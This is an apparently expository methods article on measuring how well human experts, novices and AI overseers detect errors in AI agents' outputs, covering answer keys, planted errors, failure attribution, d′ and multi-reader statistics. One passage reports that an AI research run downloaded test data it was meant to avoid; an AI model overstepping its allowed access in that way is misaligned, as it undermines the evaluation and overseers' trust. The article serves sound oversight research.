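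Live monitoring is hard to score because nobody can count the chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose someone watches an agent for an hour, catches 80% of its errors and raises four false alarms. If researchers treat each minute as a trial, the false-alarm rate is 4 in 60 and d′ is 2.34. If they treat every ten seconds as a trial, the rate is 4 in 360 and d′ is 3.13 for the same performance.

It is better to report false alarms per hour and the share of errors caught in time. The answer key should record when each error first becomes visible and when it is too late to stop it. An alarm should count as a hit only between those two moments. Researchers can also include whole sessions without errors and treat each session as one trial. If the agent pauses for approval before every action, each action is a trial and accept-or-reject verdicts are enough.

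### Claims, lines and steps

A sensible unit for locating errors is the smallest piece that someone could correct on its own, such as a claim in a report, a line of code or a step in a log. But people often disagree about which piece is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators read step-by-step solutions to problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as the same.

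If careful annotators disagree this much, a key that accepts only one step will penalize reasonable answers. The key should list every acceptable step. *RecordRoute* (2026), which tests automated diagnosis of agent failures, lists a set of accepted steps and a set of accepted culprits for each failure.

Annotators also need a rule for recurring cases. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a log in which an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The answer key placed the error in the tool's step for two of the calls and in the language model's step for the next two. A reviewer who consistently marked the model's step would have matched the key on only two of the four calls.

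Researchers must also decide whether the answer key counts an output as flawed when its reasoning is wrong but its answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 24 of the 237 solutions fit this description. If the key is based on the answer alone, a reviewer who flags the bad reasoning is scored as raising a false alarm. Researchers should base the rule on what the recipient will use, because wrong reasoning matters to someone who will reuse the method but may not matter to someone who needs only the final figure.

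### When the cause and the symptom are in different steps

Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 5, a second agent assigned to check the work misses the mistake at step 9, and a wrong total appears at step 20. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, had annotators confirm the final symptom and then trace it back to the earliest mistake that caused it, which here is step 5. *HPFA* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose replacement could have led to success, which is also step 5. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would choose step 9, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed.

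*TrajAudit* (2026) describes a way to test the chosen step in a coding agent's log. The annotators wrote a corrected version of the step, left everything before it unchanged and resumed the agent from there. If the agent then succeeds, the step probably contributed to the failure, though other steps may have contributed too. Agents can behave differently between runs, so it would be wise to resume several times from both versions of the step.

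The task in these benchmarks is to explain a known failure, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether anything is wrong. A study of error detection should therefore count a mark on any faulty step in the chain as a hit, and record separately whether the reviewer identified the cause. If a hit required identifying the cause, the study would test diagnosis as well as detection, and experts might score higher only because they are better at diagnosis.

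Annotators and reviewers both need to see each step's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 184 failures from an earlier benchmark that recorded only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of these failures, developers could not reliably tell which step was responsible. If a study withholds the inputs, some of its "misses" will be errors that nobody could have found.

### Planted and natural errors

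Researchers who plant errors know how many there are and where, but they also decide how hard the test is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. Researchers can use scores like these to compare reviewers who read the same papers, but not to determine what share of ordinary errors a reviewer would catch, because planting different errors would have changed every score.

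Natural errors are realistic, but nobody knows how many there are. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used both natural and planted errors to test an AI system that checks research papers. People examined 316 possible mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83%). This could not give a hit rate because nobody knew how many mistakes the system had missed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore planted 90 mistakes in copies of five other papers, and the system caught 60% of them.

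Their results also show that an unaltered document is rarely clean. The system flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. If 83% of those flags are correct and the system finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, the average paper contains six or seven mistakes. A "clean" paper may therefore contain several errors, and a reviewer who correctly flags them would be marked down for false alarms.

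One compromise is to collect errors that agents made and repair each one to produce the clean version. The errors are then realistic, and their locations are known. This method can use only errors that somebody has already found, so it tends to leave out the ones that are hardest to find. Including some planted errors would show whether reviewers rank in the same order on real and planted errors.

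### Clean versions and severity

Each flawed output should have a clean version that differs only in the error, so that length, subject and style cannot explain why reviewers reject one more often. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of each of 30 papers. One version had no planted errors, and the other three had four each, one apiece in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Across the three flawed versions, each type of error appeared once at each of three severity levels. Software accepted a change only if the altered passage occurred exactly once in the source and the document still compiled.

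AI reviewers can read all four versions of an output, but a person would remember the first, so each reviewer in a human study should see only one. The versions should be divided evenly among experts and novices.

Litvak did not measure false positives, so his ranking may partly reflect how readily each system comments. The winning system caught 71 errors with 512 comments, while another caught 30 with 125. But commenting more did not always help, since the winning model made 704 comments when run without extended reasoning and caught 66 errors.

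Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives as the share of a reviewer's flags that are wrong, which differs from the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory. On the clean machine-learning papers, a longer prompt cut one model's false flags from 12 to 9. Its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9% to 13% even though authors would have received fewer mistaken complaints. The average number of false flags per clean paper correctly reflects this improvement, falling from 0.8 to 0.6.

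An error's severity is also different from how hard it is to see. In the same benchmark, AI reviewers caught 71% of the "subtle" general errors in machine-learning papers, 45% of the "clear" ones and 81% of the "blatant" ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. Researchers should have people rate the harm each error would do, and should measure how hard it is to detect separately, in a pilot test.

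### Omissions

Every system in Litvak's benchmark missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted from one paper the details of preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission.

An omission is an error only if the document was required to include the missing content. Reviewers therefore need the requirements in writing, and both groups need the same list. A detailed checklist will make omissions easier to find, so it should be as detailed as what reviewers have at work.

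Since an omission has no location, the key should name the missing item, and a hit should require the reviewer to name it too. "Needs more detail" is true of almost any report, so it should earn no credit. If the reviewer asks for something that is already there, or that nobody required, that request should count as a false mark. Researchers also need to check the report with the passage removed for traces of the deletion, such as a later reference to the missing passage.

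### Matching comments to errors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had people audit a paper written by the AI research system of the same name. Language models proposed 75 false changes to the paper. The researchers removed those that were easy to find, duplicates, or almost impossible to find in the time available, and inserted the remaining 36. Eight participants each had an hour to look for errors, and recorded the location and an explanation for each one. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the system's research logs and an AI assistant that could search them.

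The group with the assistant reported 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other group reported 21, of which one matched. Of the 36 planted errors, people with the assistant found an average of 3.5 each, compared with 0.25 in the other group.

A language model compared each finding with the list of 36 errors, without being told who had written the finding or which group the writer was in. A finding counted only if it identified the specific claim that had changed. The model did the matching five times and reached the same result each time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled two doubtful cases by hand.

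Hiding the reviewer's group is good practice, although comments written with an AI assistant may read differently enough to reveal it. Repeating the comparison shows that the model is consistent, but it could make the same mistake each time. Zubeldia and colleagues ran a better check, though a small one. One of them judged 132 of their AI panel's matching decisions on one paper without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had counted a detection that the person rejected, so automated matching may slightly overcount detections.

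Queen and colleagues found a large difference between their groups, but one group had both the logs and the assistant, so either could have caused the gain. The study had no clean version of the paper, so it can't separate sensitivity from threshold. The matching also doesn't show whether the other 39 findings were false alarms or real errors in the original paper. Real errors are plausible, because an AI assistant later found that the same research run had downloaded test data it was meant to avoid.

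### Real errors that the key lacks

When a reviewer reports an error that isn't in the key, adjudicators should decide whether it is real without knowing who reported it or how many reviewers did. If it is real, researchers should add it to the key and rescore everyone. Reviewers who accepted the agent's output as clean then have a miss instead of a correct rejection.

Checking only the experts' objections to reports labeled "clean" would create a false difference between experts and novices. Suppose an expert and a novice each reject the same 60 of 100 flawed reports and the same 20 of 100 "clean" ones. Eight of those 20 contain an error, which both reviewers found. If the researchers check only the expert's objections, assuming the expert had a reason for them, the expert now has 68 hits out of 108 and 12 false alarms out of 92. The expert's d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.46, while the novice's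 stays at 1.09.

Radiologists face the same problem when they build a key by reading scans. In *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*, one radiologist marked nodules (small spots in the lung) without seeing the original report. A second radiologist then compared the marks with the report and settled the differences. This procedure can't correct an error if both sources missed the same nodule or wrongly included it. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* counted every nodule that either of two radiologists marked and that met criteria such as a minimum size. This leaves fewer real nodules out of the key, but one radiologist's false alarm can enter it.

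Even fair adjudication adds to the key only the errors that some participant found. Hit rates will therefore look too high, and whichever group makes more marks will have more influence on the key. A thorough search before the study reduces the problem. AI reviewers can help because they catch different errors. In Litvak's benchmark, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. People would still have to check each flag. Researchers should also report the results under the original key, ignoring any marks on errors that the adjudicators confirmed later.

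### When people disagree about what is correct

Deciding whether a new complaint is justified is much harder than matching a complaint to a known error. The AI judges used by Zubeldia and colleagues agreed closely when they compared reviews with the list of planted errors (correlations of 0.90 to 0.93), but much less when they decided whether a general complaint about a clean paper was justified (0.32 to 0.58). One adjudicator's opinion is therefore weak evidence that an output is flawed.

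*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement among annotators as information to keep. Calculating d′ and the AUC requires labeling every output as flawed or clean, so researchers should exclude disputed outputs from these measures. They can still compare how often experts and novices object to the disputed outputs. If experts object more often, they may be applying a stricter standard of quality rather than seeing more errors.

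A standard can also change during the study. Someone who asks an agent for a "short, readable summary" may not know what they want until they have read several, and may then reject a summary they would have accepted an hour earlier. A written standard and a few practice reports help settle the standard before scoring begins. Researchers can also repeat some early reports near the end and ask reviewers to explain their verdicts. If a reviewer now cites a rule they hadn't applied before, the standard has changed, whereas if they cite the same doubt but reach a different verdict, a change in threshold is more likely.

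When the user is the only authority on what is right, the user has to make the answer key. They can write down their final standard and apply it to all the outputs again in a new order, without seeing their earlier verdicts. The result measures how consistently the user applies their own standard, so it can't show whether an expert would do better.

### An example with five AI overseers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, changed how a recommendation looked while keeping its content the same. They tested five AI models acting as overseers, not people. Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements. One version recommended a restaurant that met them all, and the other recommended a restaurant that failed exactly one requirement. The overseer also saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the problem.

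The researchers showed each of these two versions in four displays. The first gave only the recommendation, the second added a four-step account of how the assistant had chosen it, and the third went through every requirement. The fourth also included the assistant's claim to have double-checked one requirement, which in the flawed version was the one the restaurant didn't meet. The customer reviews either identified the restaurant or didn't. Running every combination three times produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

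Across both kinds of customer review, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the longest. In 98% of hits, the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke. Checking the reason matters because some overseers rejected most recommendations, and habitual rejection would produce hits by luck. When the reviews didn't name their restaurant, longer accounts raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%.

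Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold and left sensitivity unchanged. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence on sensitivity is thin because there were so few misses. When the reviews didn't name their restaurant, the overseers missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations without an account, and d′ was 2.42. With the detailed account they missed none, and d′ was 2.66. If they had missed four with the account too, d′ would have been 1.90. Harder errors would have produced more misses and made the comparison more secure.

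The overseers' reasons also revealed a fault in the display. In about 60% of the false alarms with unnamed restaurants, the overseer objected that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants eliminated this objection and reduced false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining false alarms cited real evidence against the recommended restaurant, so some recommendations marked correct in the key may not have been clearly correct.

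A human version would need a different schedule because each model judged every task 48 times with no memory of earlier attempts. A person could judge each task only once, in one of its 16 versions, so researchers would have to spread the versions across many people.

### A specification for experts and novices

The following design compares recent graduates with financial analysts who have at least five years' experience. Both groups review agents' reports on company accounts. Researchers can check most figures in these reports exactly against the published statements.

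| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Items | 24 reports of about four pages, each in a flawed version with one known error and a matched clean version |
| Errors | Four types (wrong figure, faulty calculation, unsupported claim, omission) at three levels of harm, with one natural and one planted example of each combination |
| Prevalence | Each reviewer sees 12 flawed and 12 clean reports in random order, and knows that about half are flawed |
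| Instructions | A written standard, a request to find every error, and a statement that accepting a flawed report and rejecting a clean one are equally bad |
| Practice | Four extra reports with feedback, and no feedback after that |
| Ratings | Accept or reject, then a six-point rating of every report, with the top level reserved for "I found a definite error" |
| Marks | Any number of highlighted passages, each with a rating from 1 to 4 and a one-sentence reason, plus a box for omissions |
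| Correct mark | Any place on the key's list for that error, with a reason that fits |
| Time | Up to 20 minutes per report, in four sessions of six reports |
| Tools | The published accounts, the agent's full log, a spreadsheet and keyword search, but no AI assistant or web access |
| Adjudication | Three people from outside both groups judge every unmatched mark without knowing who made it |

The reports are divided into two lists. Each combination of type and harm has two examples. List A contains the flawed version of one and the clean version of the other, and list B reverses them. Half of the flawed reports on each list have natural errors. Equal numbers of experts and novices get each list, so both groups face the same errors.

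Flawed reports are much more common in this study than in most workplaces, which gives each person enough chances to score a hit. Telling everyone the share of flawed reports prevents experts from relying on their experience of how rare errors usually are. When flawed and sound reports are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is neutral, so any lean towards accepting or rejecting is easy to see. But the thresholds in this study won't predict how often the same people would object at work, where errors are rarer.

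The hit rate can depend entirely on the time and tools reviewers have. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short drafts about company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers differ from that AI, but they can't verify a figure without its source either. The software should therefore record which sources each reviewer opens and for how long, so that researchers can distinguish errors the reviewer never checked from those they checked and accepted.

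The researchers should first run a pilot with people who won't take part in the main study. If most of them run out of time, the reports are too long. The researchers should also replace any error that nearly everyone finds or nearly everyone misses, since it can't separate experts from novices. They should make these replacements before seeing any results from the main study.

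## How many reviewers and items does a comparison of experts and novices need?

In the design for comparing financial analysts with recent graduates, each person reads 12 flawed and 12 clean reports. If the study recruited 20 people per group, it would probably detect a difference in d′ of 0.8. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 110 people per group, or about half as many if the study used twice as many different reports. A difference of 0.5, such as a rise in d′ from 1.5 to 2, means catching 84% of errors instead of 77% at a neutral threshold. These estimates depend on how much reviewers and reports vary, which a pilot study can measure.

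A study samples both reviewers and reports to learn about analysts and graduates in general, and about the errors agents generally make. If one analyst and one graduate each reviewed 10,000 reports, the study would measure those two people precisely, but the analyst might be unusually good. If 1,000 people reviewed the same four errors, the result could depend on a single error that involves a rule every analyst learns in their first week.

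A large number of verdicts can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) uses artificial data modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judged whether 40 videos showed a lie. If the 4,240 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would be about ±0.08. The tutorial's model, which allows for differences between people and between videos, gives an interval from −0.35 to 0.38. The tutorial attributes this uncertainty to differences between the judges, but for 106 judges to produce an interval that wide, their true d′ values would need a standard deviation of nearly 2. The videos are a more likely cause, since there were only 20 lies and 20 truths, and some people look dishonest whatever they say.

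### How precise is one reviewer's d′?

The standard error of d′ is the typical distance between a reviewer's estimated and true values. Its square, the variance, has one term for the flawed items and one for the clean ones:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H)/[n_flawed × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[n_clean × φ(z(F))²].

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, and φ is the height of the normal curve. H(1 − H)/n is the usual sampling variance of a proportion, and dividing it by φ² converts it to the units of z. When a rate is near 0 or 1, the curve is low, so a small change in the rate produces a large change in z.

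For the invented expert, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, d′ is 1.48 and its variance is 1.61/n_flawed + 2.77/n_clean. With 12 items of each kind, the standard error is 0.60 and the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 2.7. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.21 and the interval is about 1.1 to 1.9. The formula is approximate, and 12 items of each kind are too few for it to be accurate.

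The standard error also depends on the mix of items. If only 10 of 200 reports were flawed, as they would be at 5% prevalence, the standard error would be 0.42 instead of 0.21, because only those 10 reports would count toward the hit rate.

The standard error of c is exactly half that of d′, so a small study is more likely to detect a difference in threshold than an equally large difference in sensitivity. Researchers could then conclude that experts and novices differ only in threshold when the study was too small to tell whether they also differ in sensitivity.

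### Pooling reviewers with different thresholds

Calculating a single d′ from everyone's combined hits and false alarms, which may seem useful when each person reviews few items, usually gives too low a figure if people's thresholds differ. Suppose two novices both have a d′ of 1.5, one with a c of +0.75 and the other with a c of −0.75. The strict novice has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and the lax one has rates of 93% and 50%. Their average rates are 72% and 28%, which give a d′ of 1.15.

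If two experts also have a d′ of 1.5 but both use a neutral threshold, their pooled d′ is 1.5. The experts then appear more sensitive than the novices, although all four people are equally good at detecting errors.

Averaging individual d′ values avoids this problem, but with few items the correction for rates of 0 and 1 lowers the average. With 12 items of each kind, the two novices' log-linear estimates would average about 1.37, which is still too low but closer to the true value than the pooled figure. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) examines when each method is less biased.

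Pooling easy and hard errors also distorts d′. If half the errors have a d′ of 0.5 and the other half 2.5, a reviewer whose threshold is midway between the averages for clean and flawed items has a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. The d′ calculated from these rates is 1.22, but the average d′ across the errors is 1.5. Pratte (2010) shows how such averaging distorts the whole ROC curve.

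### Methods from radiology

Radiology studies typically have 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 cases of each kind, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. Statisticians have developed two main ways to account for the sampling of both readers and cases.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published theirs in 1992. It uses the jackknife to measure how much each item contributes to a reviewer's score. With N items, the item's "pseudovalue" is

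N × score with all items − (N − 1) × score without this item.

If a reviewer has an AUC of 0.850 on 200 items, and leaving out one item lowers it to 0.849, that item's pseudovalue is 1.05. If leaving out another item raises the AUC to 0.851, its pseudovalue is 0.65. An analysis of variance then treats the pseudovalues as if they were separate measurements, and treats both the reviewers and the items as random samples.

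Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method analyses the reviewers' scores directly. Everyone reads the same items, so an unusually hard error will lower several reviewers' scores together, and the method allows for this. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (2005) showed that the two methods' tests have the same form.

The original Obuchowski-Rockette test was far too conservative. Chakraborty recalls in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* that he ran it on 2,000 simulated experiments with no true difference. A correct test would have found a significant difference in about 100 of them, but this one found none. Stephen Hillis then solved the problem by proposing a different formula for the degrees of freedom.

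According to *Analyzing FROC data*, both methods can compare any measure that gives each reviewer a single score, including the weighted AFROC area. But Chakraborty's justification for treating pseudovalues as separate measurements applies only to the AUC calculated directly from the ratings, so the Obuchowski-Rockette method is safer for weighted AFROC.

Researchers must also decide whether their conclusions should apply to other readers, other cases, or both. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated the sample sizes for each choice using data from radiologists who read two kinds of MRI scan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a study with five readers would need 213 cases if its conclusions are to apply to both other readers and other cases. It would need 166 if they apply to other readers but only the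 cases in the study, and 126 if they apply to other cases but only the five readers. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough for conclusions about both other readers and other cases.

### When experts and novices are different people

In most radiology studies, the same people use both of the techniques being compared, so each person's general ability cancels out. Experts and novices are different people, so differences in ability within each group add to the uncertainty. In the MRI example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study would need 8 readers if each used both techniques, but 20 if each used only one, with about 135 cases in either design.

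For two groups of J reviewers who all read the same items, the Obuchowski-Rockette test becomes

F = (J/2) × (difference between group averages)²/[S + J × max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)].

S is the variance of reviewers' scores within each group, averaged over the two groups. Cov₂ is the covariance, due to the choice of items, between the scores of two reviewers in the same group, and Cov₃ is the same for two reviewers in different groups. If every item is as hard for experts as for novices, Cov₂ and Cov₃ are equal, and the shared effect of the choice of items cancels when the groups are compared. If some items favour experts, Cov₂ is larger than Cov₃, and recruiting more reviewers doesn't reduce the uncertainty this adds.

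Suppose ten experts average an AUC of 0.85 and ten novices 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. If Cov₂ − Cov₃ is 0.0001, F is 3.6 and p is about 0.07. Leaving out that term treats the items as fixed, which raises F to 5.0 and lowers p to about 0.04. The experts are then significantly better on these items, but the evidence that they are better on such errors in general is weaker. Hillis and Schartz accept a fixed-items analysis when a study can't support the broader one, provided researchers say which conclusion they are drawing.

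The groups don't have to be the same size. *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) readers-nested-in-test study designs* (Hillis and Soh, 2023) extends the method to a comparison of 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists. The R package *MRMCaov* can also analyse designs with different people in each group.

### A regression on every verdict

Researchers can instead analyse the verdicts themselves with a probit model, a regression that predicts the z of a probability. For reviewer r and item i,

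z(probability of rejecting) = β₀ + β₁ × flawed + β₂ × expert + β₃ × flawed × expert + u_r + v_r × flawed + w_i + x_i × expert.

The variable "flawed" is +½ for a flawed item and −½ for a clean one, and "expert" is +½ for an expert and −½ for a novice. The last column of the table gives the values that reproduce the rates of the invented expert and novice.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
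| β₀ | Minus the average threshold, c, of the two groups | −0.12 |
| β₁ | Average d′ of the two groups | 1.49 |
| β₂ | Minus the difference in c (experts minus novices) | −0.74 |
| β₃ | Difference in d′ (experts minus novices) | −0.01 |
| u_r | How much more readily this reviewer objects than others in the group | – |
| v_r | How far this reviewer's d′ is from the group average | – |
| w_i | How much more suspicious this item looks than others of its kind | – |
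| x_i | How much this item's difference in suspicion between experts and novices departs from the average | – |

The claim that experts detect errors better is a claim about β₃. A negative β₂ with a β₃ near zero would mean that experts are stricter but no better at detecting errors. In the R package lme4, the model is

reject ~ flawed * expert + (flawed | reviewer) + (expert | item),

with a binomial distribution and a probit link. If each report has a flawed and a clean version, these count as two items, and the model needs an extra term for the report they share.

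If "flawed" is coded as 0 or 1 instead of ±½, the intercept gives the z-score of the false-alarm rate rather than c, and the "expert" coefficient compares the two groups' false-alarm rates rather than their thresholds.

Zloteanu and Vuorre's example compares people with different training and lets videos differ in how dishonest they look, but it has no term like x_i to let training help more with some videos than with others. In a comparison of experts and novices, leaving out x_i would make the result look too certain, because a few errors that experts are especially good at detecting could produce the whole difference.

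This model needs no correction for reviewers with rates of 0 or 1, because it estimates each person's values partly from everyone else's. It also avoids the bias from pooling. Its d′ describes a typical item instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, so it will usually be higher than a d′ calculated from overall rates, and the two aren't directly comparable.

Even after allowing for the differences in w_i, the model still assumes that the two variances are equal. When reviewers give ratings, an ordinal version of the model can estimate several thresholds and allow the variances to differ. To compare reviewers on where they marked errors, researchers would still need the Obuchowski-Rockette method.

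### Dividing a fixed budget

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. It depends on the standard error of the difference between the groups' average d′, whose square is roughly

2τ²/n + 2V/(n × m) + 2σ²/M.

Here n is the number of reviewers per group, m is the number of items of each kind that each person reads, and M is the number of different items of each kind in the study. τ is the standard deviation of true d′ among reviewers in the same group (the spread of v_r), and σ is the standard deviation of x_i. V is m times the variance of one reviewer's d′ and equals 4.38 for the invented expert.

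Suppose τ and σ are both 0.5, every reviewer reads the same items, and the researchers can pay for 960 readings, or 320 hours at 20 minutes each. The last column gives the difference in d′ that the study would have an 80% chance of finding, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Reviewers per group | Items of each kind | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
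| 10 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The middle two rows are nearly equal, so the exact division matters little as long as neither sample is very small. The first row is worse than it looks, because four people per group give a poor estimate of how much reviewers vary.

Dividing the reports into two lists, with each person reading only one, lets a study detect smaller differences without giving anyone more to read. If 20 people per group each read 12 flawed and 12 clean reports, but the two lists together contain 24 of each, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Doubling each group to 40 people lowers it to 0.64. However, with only 24 different errors, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.40, however many people took part. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 110 people per group with 24 reports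 of each kind, but fewer than 60 with 48. Writing more reports is therefore worthwhile before recruiting very large groups, especially if experts are expensive.

Researchers should replace the assumed values of τ and σ with estimates from a pilot. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting with the smallest difference that would matter in practice, rather than simply designing the main study to detect whatever difference the pilot found. They then recommend calculating how many reviewers and items the study needs, and looking for more money or accepting lower power if that many are unaffordable.

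### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Very easy items can hide a real difference between experts and novices. With 12 items of each kind, the highest possible d′ after the log-linear correction is 3.54, which a reviewer gets by making no mistakes. Suppose novices have a true d′ of 3 and experts have a true d′ of 4, both with neutral thresholds. Their corrected scores would average 2.75 and 3.24, so about half the difference would disappear.

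Very hard items have a similar effect, because both groups then have a d′ near zero. Adding reviewers would not help in either case. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations showing that the number of trials, the number of people and the difficulty of the task can all distort d′.

### No significant difference doesn't mean no difference

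The invented expert and novice have almost the same d′, 1.48 and 1.49, after 200 reports each. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.58 to +0.56, so either could be considerably better. Each would have to read about 360 reports of each kind to narrow the interval to ±0.3, and the result would still apply only to these two people.

Tops, Callens and colleagues (2014), in *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, used an ordinal probit model to compare 100 students with dyslexia and 100 without. In this study, d′ measured how well students' confidence distinguished their own right answers from their wrong ones. On a proofreading task, d′ was 0.84 for students with dyslexia and 1.02 for the others, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.197). On a dictation task, the difference was 0.32 and significant. But the 95% interval for the proofreading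 difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.43, so it could be as large as the dictation difference.

Researchers make a similar mistake when they conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in only one of them. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, had 12 doctors mark abnormalities on 200 chest X-rays, with and without help from software. The average weighted AFROC area rose from 0.680 to 0.779 for the six less experienced doctors (p = 0.011), and from 0.811 to 0.841 for the six more experienced ones (p = 0.12). Toda and colleagues conclude that the software is more useful for non-experts. They may be right, but they don't report a test of whether the gains of 0.099 and 0.030 differ from each other, which this claim requires.

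To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers should decide beforehand what range of differences would be negligible. They can claim practical equality if the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. Zloteanu and Vuorre use ±0.1 in d′ as an illustration, and none of the training effects in their data can be called negligible by that standard.

An employer who wants to hire cheaper reviewers may need to know only that novices are not much worse than experts, but showing this also takes a large study. According to Hillis and Schartz's calculations, if two groups are truly equal, showing that one group's AUC is less than 0.03 below the other's takes about as many readers and cases as detecting a true difference of 0.03.

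### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a data file with one row for each verdict, giving the reviewer, their group, the item, whether it was flawed, the verdict, the rating and the time taken. Anyone can then recalculate the results or fit a different model. The file should also include every mark reviewers made and whether it was judged to match an error. If privacy prevents this, the paper should at least give each reviewer's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, or their full table of ratings.

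The paper itself should report:

- the number of reviewers in each group, the number of different flawed and clean items, and who read which items;
- how the researchers defined "expert", built the answer key and decided whom to exclude;
- the average hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c for each group, with the standard deviation across reviewers;
- the difference in d′ with its 95% interval, whether or not it is significant;
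- which verdict counts as a hit, the sign of c, the coding of the predictors, and any correction for rates of 0 and 1;
- whether the analysis treated reviewers and items as random, with the F statistic and its degrees of freedom or all the regression coefficients;
- the estimated variation among reviewers and among items, which other researchers need to plan their own studies;
- for studies with marks, the rule for accepting a mark, the weight of each error, and whether a looser rule changes the conclusion;
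- the smallest difference that the study was designed to detect.

*Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics* (Botella and Suero, 2019) offers a way to estimate the variance of d′ across participants when a paper omits it, using the averages and variances of the hit and false-alarm rates. The averages alone are not enough, because the same averages can come from people with similar thresholds or very different ones.
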